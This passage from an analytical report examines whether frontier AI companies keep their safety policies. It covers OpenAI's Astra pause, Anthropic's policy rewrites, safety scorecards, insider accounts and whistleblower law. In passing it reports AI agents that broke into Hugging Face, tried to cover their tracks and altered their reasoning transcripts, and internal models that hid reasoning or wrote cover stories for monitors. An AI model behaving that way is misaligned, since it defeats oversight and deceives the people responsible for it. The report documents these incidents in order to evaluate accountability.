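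The possible rating led OpenAI to pause any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organizations. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still paused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the framework required safeguards even for internal use. This is the clearest case of OpenAI linking restrictions on its own research to the text of its policy.

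The duty to halt had much less visible effect. It applies when a model reaches Critical, and from August 7 to September 1 OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that the model had. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI then confirmed the rating and said in the same post that the safeguards were good enough, so an outsider who read only these announcements would conclude that the duty to halt began and ended on the same day.

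OpenAI can reasonably reply that it did the work before the formal rating, as its framework calls for when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. But the April 2025 text left OpenAI to specify the Critical standard later and didn't require it to publish that standard. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for judging whether a halt should have continued.

The costs seem to have been real. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It later extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this also took significant computing power. OpenAI also warned customers that the checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. All this information comes from OpenAI,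 but a company would have little reason to slow its customers down just to look careful.

It is less clear that the framework caused these decisions. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, so OpenAI had to secure its research systems regardless of what its policy required. A lower rating would also have been hard to defend, because Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws and had found and used two unreported flaws on a newer internal test. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

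A company whose policy was only for show might also have done much of this after the breach. But it would have been less likely to pause Astra work because of a rating it had not yet confirmed, so the August 7 decision is modest evidence that OpenAI follows its policy.

OpenAI was less careful about its other commitments. Its separate compliance document for California promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. Publishing the tiers would have taken little effort, although a tier for loss of control could have committed OpenAI to further safeguards.

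### Anthropic's six-week training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, including better protection for the model's weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

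The policy probably did not require the delay. Amodei called Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and attributed the delay to a standard the company had recently decided to adopt, rather than to a threshold in its policy. In February, Anthropic had also narrowed the situations in which it promised to delay. Like the Mythos restriction, the delay is therefore evidence about what Anthropic's leaders are willing to give up, rather than about how much the policy constrains them.

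Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

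Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from a new model even if dangerous AI arrives only three days later than it otherwise would have. The lost sales matter for judging authenticity, and the three days for judging adequacy. But the forecast gives some reason to doubt that the delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, because a company that keeps its researchers and computers busy can recover some of the lost time.

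The same group estimates that a less prominent commitment could matter more. Anthropic said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The group expects that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The company would also have to accept the wait again with each new model.

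### Marketing, incidents and sincerity

The November delay may have set Anthropic back less than the announcement suggested. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post about the announcement, one reader asked whether the pause was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the company presented a normal gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

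*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19. The company announced the delay eleven days later, when it could no longer reduce the amount raised. But the announcement could still hurt the share price, and a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors about its main product.

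Other commenters replied that a fake pause would be foolish because many employees would know, one of them would probably expose it, and Anthropic would lose a great deal of trust for a small gain. One also noted that Anthropic was moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as a quirk of the training schedule. Continuing at full speed would also have embarrassed Anthropic, because Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow down.

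These replies make an outright fake unlikely, but they don't show how much the delay cost. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see.

OpenAI's summer pause is easier to explain as a response to an incident. A sincere company should respond to incidents, but an insincere one would also secure its systems after such a public failure, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI is sincere.

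The evidence would be much stronger if a company had held back a finished model because a published rule required it, while a rival was already selling something similar and no recent incident could explain the decision. None of the four cases meets all of these conditions. The rule was clearest for Opus 4, but Anthropic was ready to comply by launch day. OpenAI delayed Astra's release while it strengthened safeguards, but the delay came just after the worst security failure the company had ever disclosed.

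## What do changes in the policies themselves show?

A company that finds a safety rule too burdensome can change the rule and stay compliant. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. A reviewer who checked only whether the company met the standard in force on launch day would have missed the change.

Outsiders can catch such edits by comparing dated versions line by line. But in May 2026, the marked-up comparisons on Anthropic's website still did not include one for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. The company linked to an explanation instead.

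Comparing versions can also reveal changes that nobody announces. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to publish the revised policy before any change took effect. In version 3.0 it promised to publish "prior to or on" the effective date, so it can now change a rule on the same day the public learns of the change.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on if-then commitments, which required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a capability threshold. Version 2.2 had four thresholds, two for weapons and two for automated AI research.

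| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had yet to define |
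| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't good enough, it promised to withdraw the model from customers or, where the problem was security, to delete the model's weights. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was sufficient.

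A footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, shows that this exception was broader than the one in the 2023 policy, which applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe.

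The promise to pause therefore always had an exception. But Anthropic described the policy on its first page as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and did not mention the exception until footnote 17.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

In version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promised at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, but protecting model weights from theft by states became a recommendation for the industry.

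Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must delay until it matches their precautions.

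Neither covers what is probably the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't. Anthropic also promised a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard a rival has, if it could do so at similar cost, but it didn't necessarily promise to delay while doing so.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. In its regular risk reports, it must cover some models that only its staff use and explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic said it would grade its progress openly.

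The new policy also provides for outside review of the risk reports. The reviewer would see an almost complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and could publish criticism that didn't reveal confidential information. But the review is required only if a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether it does. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running trials.

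Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. But it removed the written case required at AI R&D-4 and dropped hacking from the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic had listed hacking as a risk to investigate and said it would consider limited or phased access for models that were very good at it. In April, less than two months after deleting that passage, it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way, so the deletion evidently didn't mean Anthropic had stopped caring about the danger.

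### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Anthropic says the July version, 3.4, was still current on December 2.

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust when choosing them. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, it has to give them to only 200 employees, and the others get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change still weakens a check, because Anthropic had relied on staff to object if the public version left out too much.

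Anthropic also kept redefining the threshold for automated AI research. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, rather than the productivity of researchers. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain in a year.

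In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was steady or slowing. The company said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible aim. But under this definition, AI could be doing much of the work without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress dried up. The threshold would also be crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. These details matter because the threshold determines when outside review and the promises to delay can apply.

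### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. For example, to meet the ASL-3 standard, many departments had to cooperate on filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak today without something like the policy.

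The next level required protecting model weights from states, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without a pause that might last years or restrictions with much the same effect.

He also thought the policy was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, and he felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". There was similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

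Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because admitting it embarrasses his employer, but he is less well placed to judge whether the pressure affected the results. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The stakes were lower in that case because crossing AI R&D-4 required a written safety case rather than a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

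Karnofsky's other main argument is that tests often can't show whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone on evidence like this would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a simpler reason to TIME. Futurism quotes him as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic makes the same argument in the policy, saying that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

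This argument is plausible, but it could justify abandoning almost any burdensome precaution. Anthropic doesn't apply it consistently, either. In November 2026 it delayed its next large training run and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Karnofsky could say that this is the flexibility he wanted, and Anthropic had said in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought best. But if Anthropic could accept a six-week delay in November, it could probably have promised one of that length in February.

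### The critics

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to what the change implied about the old one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter argued that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time", and recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz criticizes the rewrite at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and in a follow-up he says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

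A commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked who had promised what, and who had relied on it. The question is fair, since private conversations are hard to verify. But Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The exception and the right to revise were both in the text, so Anthropic didn't break the policy by rewriting it, but it did let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

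Some critics said they had predicted this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty, and a reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so beforehand. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a clearer prediction in July 2024, quoted by Gallagher, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Their prediction deserves more weight than criticism made afterwards, but it was only partly right, because Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which were also inconvenient.

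Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They also value the disclosures about models used only inside the company. Their main worries are that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that other companies will weaken their promises without disclosing more in return. They add that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

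By November the criticism had spread well beyond specialists. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organizers cited the February rewrite as one reason for the statement. The Next Web reported that the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show widespread distrust of Anthropic but add no new evidence about what the company did.

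### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's exception, which lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release, is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in two ways. OpenAI has to wait for a release, while Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also has to stay more protective than the rival, a minimum that Anthropic's footnote didn't set. But the footnote did require Anthropic to press the government for regulation, which could have addressed the underlying problem.

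The requirement to stay ahead prevents two companies that both follow it from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other, because each has to be more careful than the other. It gives much less protection when a third company has no such rule. If that company releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could greatly reduce its own safeguards and still be more careful than its rival. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether those reductions made the world more dangerous.

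Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year before Anthropic. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Not all of its revisions have loosened the framework. It added harmful manipulation as a risk in September 2025, and in April 2026 it clarified when it would reassess updated models.

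### What scorecards measure

Several groups score these policies, which makes it easier to compare companies and to notice when a promise disappears. The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives reasoning and supporting quotations for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

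| Dimension | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

No company achieved the scores in the right-hand column. The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because other industries already have models to copy. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a senior executive in charge of risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

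All the companies shared other weaknesses. None scored even 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified.

The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification. They noted that when a company publishes no change log and no reasons for its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

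A high score for a policy's text is weak evidence of what the company does. A reviewer who rewards measurable limits would have given xAI credit for its 50 percent limit on lying, which xAI exceeded within about a week. The SaferAI researchers also checked whether a commitment was present, rather than how good it was. Anthropic's score of 34 percent predates version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the company's general promise to pause but added detailed reports, so a new score could be higher or lower. Even if the score rose, the policy would do less to stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model.

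The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' practices as well as their policies. According to SaferAI's study, it has 33 indicators in six domains. A broader index lets reviewers take account of a company ignoring its own policy, but only if they can find out about it.

Some reports that policies have weakened give too little detail to be useful. Here & Now's public radio segment *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The written summary attributes this to a new third-party review without naming it, so readers can't check which changes the review counted. "Quietly" is also a poor description of Anthropic's rewrite, which the company announced and defended at length.

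### Telling learning from avoidance

A company should revise a policy that doesn't work, so a looser rule isn't proof of bad faith. Outsiders can ask when the company made a revision, what reason it gave, whether the rule got stricter or looser, and who approved it.

An edit to a policy is most suspicious when the rule it changes is about to constrain a particular model. An earlier edit is better, but a company can still make one because it expects the rule to constrain a future model. Anthropic rewrote its policy before declaring that any model had crossed the higher thresholds, but at a time when its leaders thought that could happen within two years. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal, and he is probably right.

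A good reason for a policy change explains the whole change, and outsiders can check it. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which said that the highest level of security, SL5, was "currently not possible". But the protection that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation is roughly SL4, one level lower, and there outsiders have to rely mainly on Karnofsky's judgment that Anthropic couldn't reach that level in time. In its new policy, Anthropic also says it will try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Yet being unable to meet the old requirements was a large part of its reason for dropping them.

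A company that is learning should sometimes find that an expensive rule was too weak. If it were equally likely to find rules too strict or too weak, five changes in a row would all loosen them only about 3 percent of the time. The real odds are higher, because first drafts may well be too strict. Outsiders should also check whether they could tell if the company broke the replacement rule. They could see a missed Roadmap goal, and Anthropic has met at least one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. But that goal didn't require Anthropic to hold back a model.

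Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. We learn little from this, because the board must approve every revision and the trust is only consulted. Approval would mean more if it came from someone who could refuse and had no money at stake. One LessWrong commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned how much Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, stood to gain when Anthropic went public.

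The first three tests give different answers for different Anthropic revisions:

| Revision | Timing | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: six months between tests instead of three | After Anthropic missed a deadline | Rushed tests are worse | Looser |
| May 2025: narrower security standard | About a week before the release of Opus 4 | Few employees could steal the weights, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse | Looser |
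| February 2026: version 3.0 | Before Anthropic had to meet the higher standards | Competition, unclear tests and requirements that one company can't meet alone | Looser on delay, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026: the trust approves outside reviewers | No known conflict with a release | None in the change log | Stricter |

The May 2025 edit looks most like avoidance, though the reason given for it is reasonable, and the April 2026 change looks least like it. Version 3.0 best fits a company that promised too much, realized it, and said so before it had to break the promise, but it also fits a company that follows its policy only when doing so is easy.

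On either view, the rewrite makes it less likely that a published threshold will stop a leading company from going ahead. Karnofsky doesn't believe any of them will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's decision in August to pause some work on Astra is a partial counterexample, but the pause was short and followed a serious security failure.

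## What can employees and former employees reveal?

People inside an AI company can see whether testers had enough time, who objected to a decision and was overruled, and which safeguards were running when colleagues used a new model. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who worked at Anthropic, chose to disclose that he felt pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. Nobody could have learned this by comparing versions of Anthropic's policy.

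Current and former employees could also settle some open disputes. An OpenAI employee could say whether anyone there thought, before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready, that the rule on misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy. Someone at Google could say whether the additional tests of Deep Think covered the dangers in the company's framework. Staff and former staff have said a lot publicly since 2024, but the best-known accounts don't answer either question.

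Intelligence services usually grade the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of each report, because an honest person can repeat a false rumor. When an AI company's staff describe what happened there, it helps to ask whether they saw it themselves, what they stand to gain or lose by talking, and whether anyone with separate access has confirmed it. We also need to know whether they are describing a specific commitment or a general worry, because someone can be right that AI is very dangerous without knowing of any promise that a company broke.

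### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. In May he revealed that he had refused to sign its exit agreement, which put shares he had already earned at risk. They made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth, and news outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for stronger protections, reconstructs what happened next in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

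Vox, a news site, published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. Departing employees had to promise never to criticize OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused could lose their shares. The practice seems to go back to 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it would not cancel anyone's shares. Sam Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to take back shares, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

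Kokotajlo is an excellent source. He had firsthand knowledge of the agreement and risked most of what he owned, and both Vox's reporting and OpenAI's retreat confirmed his account. His account doesn't show that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover exit contracts, but the company may have broken federal law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted, so this remains an allegation.

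The agreements also make the lack of complaints from former OpenAI staff before May 2024 weak evidence that the company kept its promises, since people who had signed would have kept quiet either way. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had non-disparagement terms too. In July 2024, Anthropic said that it had begun removing them and would not enforce the old ones.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, stop enforcing non-disparagement terms, and not retaliate against staff who shared risk-related information. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

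The signers had seen different things. Daniel Ziegler, for example, had left OpenAI in 2021, before frontier safety policies existed. He and another signer, William Saunders, now work for Anthropic, a competitor. That might be a reason for caution, although the letter's demands would bind Anthropic too. The signers asked for the freedom to report problems and did not accuse either company of breaking a particular commitment.

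In July 2024 The Washington Post quoted an anonymous source who claimed that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests and planned a launch party before it had the results. *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, techyes' copy of an article from The Verge, reports the claim. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test models before release. Even if the source was right, OpenAI still ran tests, so the account is better evidence of poor testing than of a broken promise.

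OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power, and some people said the team never got close to that. Their account came closest to showing a breach because it described a specific commitment that someone with access to the company's records could check.

### Resignations and warnings in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who had been building safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within about a week in February 2026 and warned publicly of AI's risks. People in those jobs are well placed to notice a breach. About a week later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its general promise to pause. A warning about AI's risks doesn't show that the person who gave it objected to the rewrite, much less that the company had broken the policy it was about to replace.

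Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing to build the technology first.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of the researcher's warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that researchers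 had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Current employees rarely say such things about their employer's product, so their agreement makes the claim more credible. Saying them was probably less risky at Anthropic than it would have been elsewhere, because the company has long presented itself as the one most worried about safety. Their statements are also better evidence about whether Anthropic's policy is adequate than about whether the company follows it, since Anthropic could follow the policy perfectly and still have no reliable way to align very capable models.

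Many other AI employees shared Coxon's view. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But they could have signed without knowing anything about how their companies applied their safety policies.

### Safeguards switched off inside the companies

On September 29, 2026, Alan Chan told reporters in Washington that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in models used inside AI companies. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Chan called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not point to a specific case. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning.

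Chan and Manning are researchers at the think tank GovAI, not employees of an AI company. They had just published a paper with co-authors who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so they may hear things that other outsiders don't. Still, an analyst should treat what they say about the companies as secondhand.

The companies' own admissions are better evidence. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic made a similar admission about its misconfigured test machines. But testers have good reason to switch safeguards off when they test hacking ability, so these admissions don't show that staff use unprotected models in their everyday work. OpenAI gave more informative evidence on that point in February, when it admitted that its monitoring of staff's Codex use was not adequate for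 a safeguards report.

### What the Axios sources said

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed people "familiar with the internal debates". They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Staff who understood the possible consequences of releasing the models also feared executives would put profits first.

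OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also mentioned a delay to pretraining, six days before Dario Amodei announced one. In the replies that Mills reports, neither company denied the doubts.

Two dozen sources are much better than one, but many may have been describing the same internal argument, and some may have worked outside the companies. The following week, Anthropic announced that it would pause the general release of new advanced models, which makes the account more believable.

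It still doesn't show a breach. A company that doubts a model is safe and keeps it off the market is roughly following these policies. A breach is more likely if staff use such a model internally without safeguards the policy requires, but the sources did not name any missing safeguard.

| Account | Direct access | Motive | Corroboration | Subject | Shows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo on exit terms | Yes | Risked most of his wealth | Vox's reporting, OpenAI's retreat | Exit contracts | Not of a safety policy, possibly of federal law |
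| People familiar with OpenAI's superalignment team | Probably | Unknown | Several people, no published records | A specific computing pledge | Probably |
| Source on rushed tests | Unclear | Unknown | Weak | A loose promise to test | No |
| Right to warn letter | Yes, though some of it was old | Two signers later joined a competitor | Thirteen signers | Freedom to speak | No |
| February 2026 resignations | Yes | Gave up their jobs | Weak | General worry | No |
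| Coxon | Yes | Gave up his job | Two serving colleagues, in part | General worry | No |
| Chan and Manning | No | Had a related paper to promote | Company admissions, about tests only | Internal safeguards in general | No |
| Axios's sources | Varied | Unknown | Anthropic's later pause | General worry | No |

### Where an employee can report a breach

California's AI transparency law, SB 53, gives staff two levels of protection. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that the act protects all employees who report violations of the law. It protects only "covered employees", whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. It is unclear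 exactly who counts as covered, and the act protects only people whose employment contracts are under California law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

SB 53 makes the frameworks published under it binding, so an employee who reports a breach of one is reporting a violation of law. But OpenAI does not use its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, so an employee who saw the company break only that framework might have no violation to report. The employee would then need to be a covered employee with evidence of a catastrophic risk.

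Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, and must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with any officer or director accused in the report (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). A whistleblower who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

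Staff can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act directly to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online channel in November 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, the act's own protections for people who report breaches start in August 2026. EU whistleblower law also covers former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or when the public is in imminent danger.

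The United States has no comparable federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, it would protect people who report violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The last of these matters most because the employee would not have to show that anyone broke the law. SB 53 sets a higher bar when no law has been broken, requiring a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

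Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on retaliation. Congress had passed none of these by late August. In September three senators were negotiating a separate AI safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that Coxon's resignation was a large part of their motivation.

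### Companies' own channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, anonymously if they wish. If the breach looks intentional, the company classifies it as misconduct, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Otherwise, it is an "AI Safety Concern", and the compliance team reviews it with experts in a process that OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation".

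OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since many safety decisions involve honest disagreement, and treating each one as possible misconduct could make people afraid to decide anything. But the review is meant to check whether the right people decided with enough information, not whether they followed the framework. Compliance can refer the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or to a committee of the board. The Safety Advisory Group had already backed OpenAI's interpretation in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so an employee's complaint might have gone back to the people who made the decision.

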